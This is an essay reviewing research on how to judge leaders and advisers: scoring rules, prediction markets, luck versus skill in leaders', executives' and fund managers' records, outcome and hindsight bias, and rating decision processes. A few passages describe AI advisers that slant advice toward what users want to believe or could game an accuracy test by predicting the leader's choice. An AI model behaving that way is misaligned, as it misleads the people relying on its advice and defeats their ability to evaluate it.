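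*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, explains that asking one expert for both a recommendation and a forecast creates a different temptation, which is to recommend an option because its result is easy to predict. Suppose a leader pays an adviser on hostage rescues by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability of success and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), where lower is better. An honest adviser who recommends a raid with a 70% chance of success expects a score of 0.21. The adviser could get a perfect score of 0 by recommending a raid that is certain to fail and forecasting that failure.

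Their remedy is to give the adviser a share in the leader's result. A company can do this with stock, but a government would first have to agree on how to measure the success of a war or a pension reform as a number. Even then, the payment can reward honesty only about the recommended option's expected value. Also rewarding the adviser for revealing the chance of a particular disaster would distort the recommendation.

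Competition between forecasters can remove their incentive to steer the decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes paying each forecaster for being more accurate than the others. If the leader chooses a more predictable option, everyone's forecast becomes easier, so nobody gains an advantage. The leader can then always take the best option. Hudson's central proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which is unlikely in a crisis. In a simple simulated environment, training AI models to compete this way made their predictions more accurate and removed manipulation they had learned earlier.

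Sometimes the leader's choice doesn't affect the thing an adviser needs to predict. A government deciding whether to stockpile a vaccine will learn whether the disease arrives, whatever it decides. If it also knows how much the vaccine would help, it can value both options afterwards. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) uses this kind of fact to score recommendations whether or not anyone follows them. This seldom works for wars and reforms, because the choice changes the events that follow.

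### Why a conditional price is not an effect

A prediction market's prices can mislead a leader even if every bettor is honest. In 2022, a play-money market put the chance of a nuclear weapon being launched in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and the implied chance was 5.4% if it did not. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight points out that a declaration would also reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive, and aggressive leaders might take other dangerous steps. A leader who attributes the whole difference to the no-fly zone may therefore overestimate the risk it would cause. An AI adviser that estimates the risk from past cases can make the same mistake.

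Letting the market decide keeps the leader's hidden motives out of the decision, but it creates another problem. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a later essay by the same blogger, gives an example with two coins. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. The market flips the coin with the higher price, and everyone who bet on the other gets a refund. A trader knows that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails.

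A is slightly better, but the trader should pay more for B if other traders are likely to discover which type it is. If B always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund. If it always lands heads, the trader will win. A contract on B could therefore be worth nearly $1, while one on A is worth 60 cents.

Hanson replied that the market would settle on the estimate that wins bets, and that leaders should use it too. Another commenter argued that the distortion fades when a trader's own bids might cause an option to be chosen, so the best option could still get the highest price. dynomight answered that nobody had stated the assumptions under which prices would match effects.

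Random choice would solve the problem here too. dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On a 20, a coin toss decides and the bets count. On any other number, bettors get a refund and the leader decides freely, using the prices as a guide. This could work for research grants, but dynomight would not want NATO to decide on a no-fly zone this way. Hanson has suggested counting bets only when a vote is nearly tied, because chance then largely determines the result. That avoids deliberate randomness, but a close vote can affect what happens next, for instance by leading the losing side to reject the result.

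### How well the assumptions fit governments

Babichenko's positive results require a long series of decisions whose outcomes appear immediately. Governments have only short series and slow outcomes, and Babichenko expects delays to make identification harder. The impossibility results are more robust because they hold even with unlimited data, immediate outcomes and a public that agrees on what it wants, which real publics seldom do.

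Human advisers usually care about more than winning a test. Many want a particular policy. A general whose service would gain from a war, for example, has a reason to overstate the chances of winning it. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, designed payments that can keep such experts honest.

An AI adviser may be designed to please its user. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off its user feels. It slants its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who expect this can correct for the slant, but they still learn less, because the advice depends less on the facts. Such an adviser would also defeat the matching test. If it recommended whatever it predicted the leader would choose, the leader would get credit for every match, and the public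 would conclude that the leader knew more than the AI even if the leader knew far less.

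## What outcome records show about leaders, executives and investors

Real records are much shorter than the endless ones theorists imagine, but researchers can pool the results of hundreds of people. They can use figures such as economic growth under national leaders, profits under company executives and returns under fund managers. Luck affects all of these, so it is hard to tell how much the person in charge contributed.

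### Shuffling leaders' terms

When leaders serve short terms, some of the match between who is in office and how the economy performs is bound to be luck. Suppose a country's economy grows by 4% in each of leader A's two years and by 1% in leader B's single year. Growth then matches the leader in office perfectly, but there are only three figures to match. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, devised a test that measures how much of such a match is due to luck.

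Berry and Fowler first calculate the share of the variation in growth that leaders seem to explain. They then shuffle the order of each country's leaders, keeping the length of every term and leaving the growth figures where they are. In the example, B now comes first and A gets the second and third years, with growth of 4% and 1%. The share explained drops from 100% to 25%. They repeat the shuffle 1,000 times and count how often the shuffled terms explain more than the real ones. If that rarely happens, growth really did tend to change when leaders changed.

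Moving whole terms matters because luck can last for years. A long boom makes whoever is in office look good, and it does the same for a made-up term that falls within it, so both the real and the shuffled figures include this kind of luck. For US mayors, shuffled terms explained 60.6% of the variation in job growth on average, almost exactly as much as the real terms did.

| Leaders | Result measured | Explained by real terms | Explained by shuffled terms, on average | Shuffles that beat the real terms |
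|---|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders, all countries | Economic growth | 27.5% | 24.4% | 0.3% |
| Countries that were always autocracies | Economic growth | 17.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% |
| Countries that were always democracies | Economic growth | 38.9% | 39.1% | 50.6% |
| US governors | Income growth | 16.6% | 15.4% | 23.9% |
| US governors | Change in property crime | 18.2% | 16.6% | 3.8% |
| US mayors | Job growth | 60.8% | 60.6% | 42.9% |
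| Chief executives | Return on assets | 13.6% | 14.7% | 41.1% |
| American football coaches (NFL) | Games won | 35.0% | 31.8% | 1.5% |
| Basketball coaches (NBA) | Games won | 41.5% | 31.5% | under 0.1% |

Berry and Fowler estimate that a national leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to yearly economic growth. Over twenty years, that would make an economy about a third larger. They attribute 24% of the variation in growth to leaders. This figure seems to be a ratio of standard deviations, since 1.5 points is about a quarter of growth's standard deviation of 6 points. As a share of variance, the measure used in most research on executives, it would be only about 6%.

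Governors seem to affect state revenue, federal aid and property crime, but not income or employment. Mayors had no detectable effect on any of six outcomes, including crime, even though they appoint police chiefs. For chief executives, only one of nine measures, the amount of cash a company holds, showed a statistically significant effect. Nine independent tests would produce at least one such result 37% of the time even if chief executives had no effect.

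Coaches had the clearest effects. They pursue an aim that everyone agrees on, play many games a season, and face opponents whose strength researchers can measure and adjust for. A head of government's decision about a war is harder to study because none of these conditions hold.

Leaders may matter even when a test finds no differences between them, because the test compares only people who held the job. If elections or company boards let through only candidates of similar ability, those leaders' results will look alike, even though a person picked at random might do far worse.

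The test can also go wrong if results affect when leaders leave. If voters remove a leader after a bad year, the term ends with bad results even if the leader did nothing to cause them. Berry and Fowler found that the link between results and departures was weak in politics. They simulated leaders who made no difference but whose terms depended on results as much as real leaders' terms do. The test wrongly found that leaders mattered about 5% of the time, which is the error rate it is designed to have.

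### Leaders who died in office

When a leader dies from illness or an accident, the timing of the change in leadership is unrelated to the economy. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000. They excluded assassinations, which may result from a country's troubles. They compared economic growth in the five years before and after each death to see whether the change was unusually large in either direction.

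The variance of changes in growth around leaders' deaths was 31% higher than in normal times, which again implies that one standard deviation of leader quality is worth about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. When Jones and Olken repeated the test as if the deaths had happened five years earlier, they found nothing unusual.

The average change in growth was close to zero, so the deaths are evidence that leaders differ, but not that the leaders who died were generally better or worse than their successors. China's yearly growth averaged 1.7% under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after his death. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died. These are among the most dramatic cases, and growth did not noticeably change after many of the other deaths.

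The effect came from autocracies, where a standard deviation of leader quality made a difference of 2.1 points. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies, and Berry and Fowler later found the same with their own method. Inflation also changed after autocrats died. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in civil or foreign wars, but they warn that wars may be too rare for a change to be detectable from 57 deaths. Their method works best on outcomes that every country reports every year, while many strategic decisions concern rare events.

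A sudden death can also disrupt an economy regardless of who takes over. In simulations by Berry and Fowler, even a fairly small disruption produced false positives in a test similar to Jones and Olken's but barely affected the shuffling test. Jones and Olken's results generally remained strong when they excluded the first two years after each death. Since the two methods have different weaknesses and give nearly the same figure, the effect on growth is probably real.

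### Which leaders were the good ones

Evidence that leaders differ does not show whether a particular leader was good. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate how much each of 650 leaders who had held office for at least three years contributed to economic growth. They could distinguish only about 45 from a leader with no effect.

They also found that average growth during a leader's time in office is a worse guide to the leader's effect than assuming every leader has the same effect. Their simulations assume that leaders' true effects vary by 1.5 points, lasting differences between countries by 1 point, and yearly luck by 5 points. For a leader who serves five years, the average growth rate misses the true effect by about 2.4 points (√(1² + 5²/5)). Guessing zero for every leader would miss by only 1.5 points. On these figures, the average becomes the better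 guide only after twenty years in office.

Easterly and Pennings get better estimates by shrinking each leader's average towards that of a typical leader, usually by a factor of about six. If a country grows six points faster than expected, they would credit its leader with about one point. The published version, Easterly and Pennings (2025), uses a more robust uncertainty calculation and reaches the same conclusion. It also finds that good and bad leaders are not much easier to identify in non-democracies than in democracies. According to the earlier version, this is because autocrats' effects vary more, but so does growth in their countries.

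Even the few leaders who stand out may owe something to luck. The highest estimate is for Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana. Prospectors found diamonds there a year after Khama took office in 1966, and a statistical model that uses only growth rates cannot separate the effect of the diamonds from Khama's own. The most clearly negative estimate is for Raoul Cédras, a general who overthrew Haiti's elected president. The coup brought on crippling foreign sanctions, so the bad growth at least followed from Cédras's own decision.

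Sports records are easier to interpret, but it still takes years of them to identify a skilled coach. Berry and Fowler simulated football leagues in which coaches made no difference. In 62% of them, at least one coach had a first season as good as the best in NFL history. No real coach's record was convincing evidence of skill until the fifth season. Bill Belichick's 17 seasons with the New England Patriots were convincing, because only five of 10,000 simulated leagues produced a coach who did as well for as long. Berry and Fowler conclude that it will usually be hard to tell whether a leader who served a single four-year term was talented or lucky.

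### The dispute over chief executives

Berry and Fowler's results for executives contradict decades of management research. Most studies in that research divide the variation in profits among the year, the industry, the company and the chief executive, and they typically attribute about 15% to the chief executive.

Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that much of the variation in profits credited to executives was luck. Fitza kept the real companies and executives' terms but replaced the profit figures with random numbers. Executives seemed to explain 17.7% of the variation in real profits and 13.3% of the variation in the random numbers. Fitza concluded that executives' effect on real profits could clearly be distinguished from chance for only 4% to 5% of the variation.

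Quigley and Graffin (2017) replied in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* that Fitza had used a poor measure. The share of variation it attributes to executives can only rise as a researcher adds more of them, even if they make no difference. With a standard adjustment for this, executives explained 13% of the variation in real profits and none in the random numbers. In a multilevel model, which accounts for executives being grouped within companies and companies within industries, they explained 22% and 0.1%.

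Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, executives' influence is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method researchers use. The random numbers in the original study were independent of each other, but a company's good luck often lasts for several years. This can make a large difference. In Berry and Fowler's study of mayors, shuffled mayoral terms seemed to explain more than half of the variation in job growth, even after the standard adjustment. Quigley and Graffin's figure of 0.1% therefore doesn't show that their model can filter out lasting luck, only luck that changes every year.

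Repeating the older methods on more data will not settle this, because a method that counts lasting luck as skill will do so in a large sample too. The same problem could affect *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (Hambrick and Quigley, 2014), which refined the usual method and found a larger CEO effect, even though a later team confirmed the result in a much bigger sample, according to the replication database FORRT. Another weakness, which Shimao, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting the CEO effect through a machine learning lens*, is that nearly all earlier studies tested their models on the same data they had used to fit them.

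A more promising approach compares real changes of executive with imaginary ones. In *CEOs and Firm Performance*, Koren, Orban and colleagues (2025) used records of all Hungarian companies from 1992 to 2022. An executive with a short record can look better than the last one by luck alone, so they also assigned imaginary changes at random to companies whose leadership had stayed the same. After accounting for luck in this way, they found that a better executive raised a company's performance by 3% and a worse one lowered it by 2%. These effects are modest and concern only the running of the business, because the model treats strategic decisions as the owners' responsibility.

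*Do CEOs actually matter?* (Diamond, 2026), an excerpt from the geographer Jared Diamond's book on leadership, *Profits, Prophets, Coaches, and Kings*, cites an estimate that executives account for 29% of the variation in earnings. It does not mention Fitza's objection. Diamond adds that if executives had no effect, companies could replace them with coin tosses. That doesn't follow, because the estimate would also be zero if all executives were equally competent. Diamond argues more persuasively that executives matter more where they have more freedom, as in perfume companies compared with public utilities. This fits the finding that autocrats affect growth more than democratic leaders do.

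Diamond's critics doubt that such studies can settle who led well. The historian Marc Levinson, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Judging leadership is not a science*, gives the example of Jack Welch, who ran General Electric from 1981 to 2001. Its stock market value rose by 4,000% in that time, and admirers called Welch the manager of the century. But much of the profit came from lending, and the company needed a government bailout in the 2008 financial crisis. Researchers who stopped in 2001 would have ranked Welch among the best executives ever, but with ten more years of results they might have blamed him for the near-collapse. Collecting more data on other executives would not help them decide which end date to use.

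### Fund managers

Fund managers should be easier to judge, because they produce a return every month that investors can compare with the market. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010), Eugene Fama and Kenneth French studied actively managed US share funds from 1984 to 2006. They subtracted each fund's average margin over its benchmark from its monthly returns, which removed any skill but kept the realistic ups and downs. They then drew months at random to create 10,000 alternative histories and compared the best and worst funds in these with the best and worst real funds.

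Few of the real funds had enough skill to cover their costs. When Fama and French added the fees back, the results of the very best and very worst funds were more extreme than luck alone would produce. They estimated that true skill differs between managers by about 1.25 percentage points of annual return.

Some managers therefore have skill, but investors will struggle to find them. If a manager is one standard deviation above average in skill and the fund's margin over the market fluctuates by five percentage points a year, it would take 64 years to tell that skill from luck.

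### When extreme success is a bad sign

Spectacular successes come more often from big risks than from good judgment, so looking only at them is a poor shortcut for finding good advisers. Suppose half of all advisers are careful, with results that average 1 point above normal and have a standard deviation of 1 point. The other half are gamblers, whose results average zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. If results within each group follow a bell-shaped curve, about three quarters of the advisers who score between 1 and 2 points are careful, but more than 98% of those who score above 4 are gamblers.

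In their 2010 paper *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found this pattern among professional economists. Those who correctly predicted extreme events in a Wall Street Journal survey tended to have worse forecasting records overall. Someone who often makes extreme predictions will occasionally get a famous one right.

Extreme success can also be misleading when nobody gambles deliberately. Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that if early success makes later success more likely, the top performers may be less skilled on average than those just below them. A product that happens to sell well in its first month gets more shelf space and more reviews, so its maker can finish far ahead of more skilled rivals.

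Company boards reward luck even when they could measure it. In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan estimated how much of American oil companies' profit came from changes in the world oil price, over which executives have almost no influence. Executives' pay rose as much for a dollar of this lucky profit as for any other dollar. Companies with better oversight, such as a large shareholder on the board, paid less for luck. The good reasons a board might have for letting pay follow the oil price, such as keeping an executive whom rivals now want to hire, would not explain this difference.

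### Crediting an AI tool with its users' success

Faster economic growth in countries whose governments use an AI adviser would be weak evidence for the seller that the adviser works, because well-run governments may be the first to buy such a system, and a booming economy makes it easier to afford.

Researchers could adapt the shuffling test by moving the dates on which governments started using the system. But the test works for national leaders partly because growth has little effect on when they leave office, whereas governments choose when to adopt a system and may do so just as their circumstances change. The closest equivalent to a leader's death would be a system that shut down for reasons unrelated to its users, such as its owner's bankruptcy.

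The effect would also have to be large, because in Berry and Fowler's simulations their test could not reliably detect differences of about 0.3 points of growth a year between leaders. Good advice could easily have an effect too small to detect, since an adviser may change only a few decisions, while a new autocrat can change every policy at once. Any effect the test did find would be an average over many governments, and would not show whether the system had improved any particular decision.

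Widespread use would make the comparison even harder. If every government consulted an equally good system, their records would show no difference between systems, even if all the governments were making better decisions than before.

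## How knowing the outcome changes judgments of the decision

Leaders make too few strategic decisions for anyone to learn much from their track records, so most judgments come from people who study a single decision. These reviewers nearly always know how the decision turned out. Psychologists have tested how this knowledge affects people's judgment by showing them the same decision with different outcomes.

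### One operation, two endings

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments with students. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions. One case was about a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His doctor decided to operate. In one version the operation succeeded, and in the other the man died.

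The students rated the quality of the doctor's thinking from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor had the same information both times. Across all the matched cases, successes scored 0.70 points higher than failures.

Each student saw both versions, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said it should not, but their ratings had still varied with the outcomes. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

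Some students might have suspected that the doctor knew more than the description revealed. The third experiment made this unlikely by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The result of the option he turned down also affected their ratings. They rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have won. People who judge strategic decisions almost never see the result of the rejected option, but this experiment suggests that seeing it would also bias their judgment.

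In the last experiment, outcomes led students to prefer the worse decision-maker. They imagined a partner who drew cards for both of them, and each would win $20 if the card was red. The partner could draw from an ordinary deck or from a mystery deck with an unknown mix of colours. In one version, the partner lost with the mystery deck, switched to the ordinary deck, and lost again. Switching was sensible, because a black card suggests that the mystery deck contains more black cards. In another version, the partner won with the mystery deck, switched anyway, and won again. Switching made less sense in this case. Of the 29 students whose partner won, 13 became more willing to let the partner choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 whose partner lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

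A few students in the fourth experiment defended the use of outcomes by treating luck as a lasting trait. One wrote that a good result shows a doctor "has good luck with his decisions".

### A larger replication

An experiment with 20 students gives only a rough estimate of the size of an effect. For *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) publicly registered their plans, then repeated the bypass case online with 692 people. Each person read only one version, as someone judging a real decision would.

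| Study | Who decided | Average rating if the operation succeeded | Average rating if the patient died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Doctor | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| 1988 | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2023 | Doctor | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| 2023 | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

In the replication, ratings of the decision were 1.10 standard deviations higher after a success than after a death when the doctor decided, and 0.77 higher when the patient did. These are large effects for a psychology experiment. All participants knew the outcome when they rated the decision, so the study can't show whether success raised the ratings, death lowered them, or both.

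The replication also changes how we should interpret the original result. Most of the students Baron and Hershey asked thought outcomes should not count. Aiyer and colleagues put the same question to all their participants, and the average answer was about 4.3 on a scale where 5 meant that outcomes definitely should count. Only 44 people leaned towards saying that outcomes should not count. They still rated decisions with good outcomes 0.64 standard deviations higher than those with bad outcomes, though the group is too small to estimate the effect precisely. Most participants, however, were applying a standard they believed in, so reminding them to ignore the outcome would probably achieve little unless someone also persuaded them that it was irrelevant here.

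Aiyer and colleagues added questions about the decision-maker's responsibility and what other people would have done. People held the decision-maker more responsible after a success (6.0 out of 7) than after a death (5.5). After a success, they also thought more strongly that most people would have made the same choice. In an exploratory analysis, this belief accounted for about 15% of the outcome's effect on ratings of the decision.

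### Doctors who review other doctors

Professional experience does not remove the effect. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the care in 21 cases in which patients had come to harm. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary.

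Outcome bias shifts reviewers' judgments in the same direction, but reviewers of the same case also disagree with each other, which is called judgment noise. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) measured this noise among experienced doctors, trained for the task, who read hospital records and judged whether better care could have prevented each death. In the British data, only 27% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the cases. The rest arose because some doctors were harsher than others and because doctors reacted differently to particular cases. The American figure was about 23%. A hospital would need to average about 11 independent reviews of each death to raise the British figure to 80%, according to a standard formula.

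These percentages partly reflect how rarely doctors consider a death preventable. Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, found a reliability of only 14% for a single reviewer, but 80% of the ratings were zero on a scale from 0 to 100. When most ratings are the same, even a few disagreements make up much of the variation. However, reviewers disagree about the cases that matter, those where the death might have been preventable. In *Trauma-related preventable death* by Mikdad, Hakkenbrak and colleagues (2024), five specialists reviewed 36 deaths from severe injuries. They agreed unanimously on 15, all of which they judged unpreventable.

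Reviewers agree more about what happened than about what would have happened with different care. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* reports good agreement on whether medical care harmed a patient, but only fair agreement on whether the harm was preventable. Asking narrower questions can also improve agreement. *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization* describes a checklist for reviewing surgical deaths. Reviewers who used it agreed closely on whether poor decision-making had played a part (0.85 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

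The reviewers could agree and still be wrong, because they all knew that the patient had died and could share the same bias. Adding reviewers averages out their individual errors but doesn't reduce a bias they share. If a government appoints ten experts to examine a failed operation, their verdict will be more consistent than one expert's but may be just as unfair.

### Coaches who review themselves

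People also seem to give outcomes too much weight when they judge their own decisions, even though they know exactly what they knew at the time. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, found that professional American football coaches were more likely to change strategy after a narrow loss than after a narrow win. They later found the same in professional basketball.

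*The Blame Game*, Price's article in Behavioral Scientist, describes the basketball data, which cover more than 20,000 games. Coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. But teams that lost by one point and teams that won by one point had almost the same success over the five games before and after, so the narrow result gave almost no information about how good a team was.

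Coaches also reacted to their opponents' luck with free throws, the unopposed shots a team gets after certain fouls. When opponents made 80% of these shots instead of 70%, coaches were about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up. The effect is small, but coaches have practically no influence over how well opponents shoot free throws. Meier, Flepp and Franck, in *Replication*, confirmed that coaches react differently to narrow losses and narrow wins.

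Some coaches may change players to satisfy an owner who dislikes losing. In that case, the owner is overreacting to the result, and the coach is responding sensibly to the owner. Either way, the changes seem to do harm. BYU's *moral victories might spare you losing again* reports the economists' estimate that hasty changes cause each team about one extra loss per season.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how probable it was beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving people short scenarios and asking how likely various outcomes were. He told some of them which outcome had occurred and asked them to answer as if they didn't know. As Baron and Hershey explain, these people gave that outcome a higher probability than people who really didn't know. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts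 in the scenario they considered relevant.

People's memory of their own predictions shifts in the same way. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events during the trips. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

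Suppose a hostage rescue with a 70% chance of success fails. A reviewer with hindsight bias might conclude that the government should have seen that the chance was only 50%. A reviewer with outcome bias might accept the 70% figure and still think less of the decision because it failed. Baron and Hershey stated the probabilities in their cases so that they could measure outcome bias separately from hindsight bias. Strategic decisions seldom come with an agreed probability, so both biases can affect the same verdict, including that of a public inquiry.

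### When outcomes are fair evidence

A reviewer who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew has good reason to consider the outcome. John Hershey and Jonathan Baron returned to this point in *Judgment by Outcomes: When Is It Justified?* (1992). In the hostage example, an observer who can't tell which plan the leader picked is right to think less of the choice after a failure. If the observer then learns from the file that the leader picked the stronger plan, the failure no longer counts against that choice.

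Citizens usually don't have all the information a leader has about a war or a banking crisis, because much of it is secret. Leaders also have reasons to misrepresent what they knew. In their 1988 paper, Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers want to deceive their evaluators. Voters who think less of a government after a disaster are therefore not necessarily biased, although a single result usually justifies only a modest change of opinion.

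This defence may apply to part of what Caplan and colleagues found. The anaesthetists in their study had only a written description of each case, and a permanent injury could reasonably make them suspect a mistake the description left out. The defence doesn't apply to the roulette gambles, because the students knew everything relevant.

### Remedies

The surest way to keep the outcome from influencing reviewers is to hide it. A ministry could give them only the documents that existed on the day of the decision. This can work for obscure decisions, but reviewers will already know how a famous war ended. They can also infer the outcome if only bad outcomes lead to a review. Kobewka and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers were prone to hindsight bias because they knew every patient had died. Including decisions that turned out well would help to disguise the outcome. But hiding the outcome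 also removes fair evidence, so reviewers who suspect the file is incomplete may want to give one verdict before they learn the outcome and another afterwards.

Thinking about how events could have gone differently can reduce hindsight bias. In a 1988 experiment, Hal Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Those who had to list a reason why each diagnosis might be correct showed less hindsight bias than those who did not. But Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found in 2002 that asking people for ten ways an event could have turned out differently increased the bias. People found it hard to think of so many, and seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that the outcome had been inevitable.

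Recording estimates in advance protects against faulty memory. If a leader wrote down a 70% chance of success, the record can correct a later memory of 90% and refute critics who claim that everyone expected failure. But it won't prevent outcome bias. Participants in the bypass experiments were told that the operation had an 8% death rate, and they still rated the doctor's decision lower when the patient died.

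Directing attention to the reasons behind a decision may reduce outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues, in which people showed less outcome bias when the researchers emphasised the decision-makers' intentions before asking for a rating. Knowing about the bias is not enough to prevent it, as Baron and Hershey's students showed.

### Blame when AI advisers are involved

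AI advisers make it harder to work out why a decision went wrong, because the leader may have followed bad advice, rejected good advice or combined the two badly. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this with 26 people who played six rounds of a naval battle game. Each player had five aircraft to divide between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI system recommended how many should defend, and another how many should attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and saw their final score at the end.

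Neither system gave the best possible advice. The defence adviser tended to send several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, but players scored better when they sent them later and gradually. The timing of attacks affected scores less. Yet after a bad game, players often kept their approach to defence and delayed their attacks, while after a good game they were more likely to keep their attack timing. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of their strategy, and therefore the wrong adviser.

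The evidence for misplaced blame is indirect, because Parakh and Feigh inferred it from changes in play. Players may have delayed attacks to keep aircraft in reserve for defence, as Parakh and Feigh suggest, without blaming the attack adviser. Difficulty also changed between games, and any game played right after a hard one was easier, so some players may have been adapting to a weaker enemy.

The experiment also had no version with immediate results and none without AI advisers, so we can't tell from it how much the delay or the AI advice contributed to the mistakes. Players could even watch a running score during each game. A leader whose pension reform fails after ten years would have far more decisions and advice to sort through, and probably no reliable memory of which adviser recommended what.

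## Rating the decision process without using the outcome

Some researchers rate the process behind a decision instead of its outcome. They read minutes, memos and memoirs to see whether the group considered enough options, looked for the right facts and prepared for failure. They can do this even for a decision that happens only once, but the rating is useful only if these practices lead to better decisions.

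### What raters look for

Most research of this kind on governments uses a list that the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann published in 1977. Janis is best known for the theory of groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group care so much about agreeing that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. The list has seven symptoms of defective decision-making, and a rater counts how many are present. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) reproduces the list.

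Suppose a large bank is about to fail, and a prime minister has one Sunday to act before the markets open. Officials offer three options: guarantee every deposit, sell the bank to a rival, or close it and repay only insured depositors. The prime minister chooses the guarantee. A rater who reads the file might score the decision like this:

| Symptom | What the file shows | Present? |
|---|---|---|
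| Incomplete survey of alternatives | Officials compared three workable options | No |
| Incomplete survey of objectives | Everyone discussed stopping the panic, but nobody raised the cost to taxpayers | Yes |
| Failure to re-examine the preferred choice | The finance minister spent an hour arguing against the guarantee | No |
| Failure to re-examine rejected alternatives | The rival bank improved its offer at 8 p.m., but nobody reopened the question | Yes |
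| Poor information search | Officials phoned the central bank and two foreign regulators | No |
| Selective bias in processing information | The summary left out the highest estimate of the bank's losses | Yes |
| Failure to develop contingency plans | Nobody planned for a run on other banks | Yes |

The decision has four of the seven symptoms. Counting them gives each the same weight, though they are rarely equally serious. If the missing estimate would have persuaded the prime minister to sell the bank, that omission did more damage than the other three symptoms together.

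Ronald Howard and Carl Spetzler, pioneers of decision analysis, avoid this problem with a checklist of six elements: suitable framing of the problem, creative and feasible alternatives, reliable information, clear values and trade-offs, sound reasoning, and commitment to action. They hold that a decision is only as good as its weakest element. By their standard, the poor information about losses would make the whole decision poor, however well the ministers argued.

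American intelligence agencies check analysts' reports against the nine standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203. For example, analysts must describe how reliable their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. Another standard is accuracy, which a rater usually can't check until later.

These scores mean little unless raters agree. In a 2019 study, Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues had 15 people use a scoring guide based on the directive to rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual raters agreed poorly despite their training, but averages across several raters were reliable. The researchers recommend at least three raters per report, and they expect reports on real problems to be harder to rate.

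### Whether good process goes with good results

Janis argued from case studies. In 1961, President Kennedy's advisers failed to question weak assumptions behind the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which ended in disaster. The next year, Kennedy's team deliberated much more carefully over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the crisis ended well. Janis picked clear successes and failures and then judged the process behind each one. Schafer and Crichlow (2010) point out in *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations* that this method risks bias.

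A study of the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger has a similar weakness. The psychologists James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer coded statements in the official report on the accident and found twice as many signs of groupthink as signs against it, but they had no successful launch for comparison. Signs of groupthink became relatively more common in the last day before the launch, but Aldag and Fuller note that this may simply show people converging on a decision, as any group must.

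Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, ran a more systematic test. They scored presidents' decisions in 19 international crises for the seven symptoms, and outside experts rated how each crisis affected US interests and international conflict. When the decisions showed more symptoms, the crises tended to end worse on both measures.

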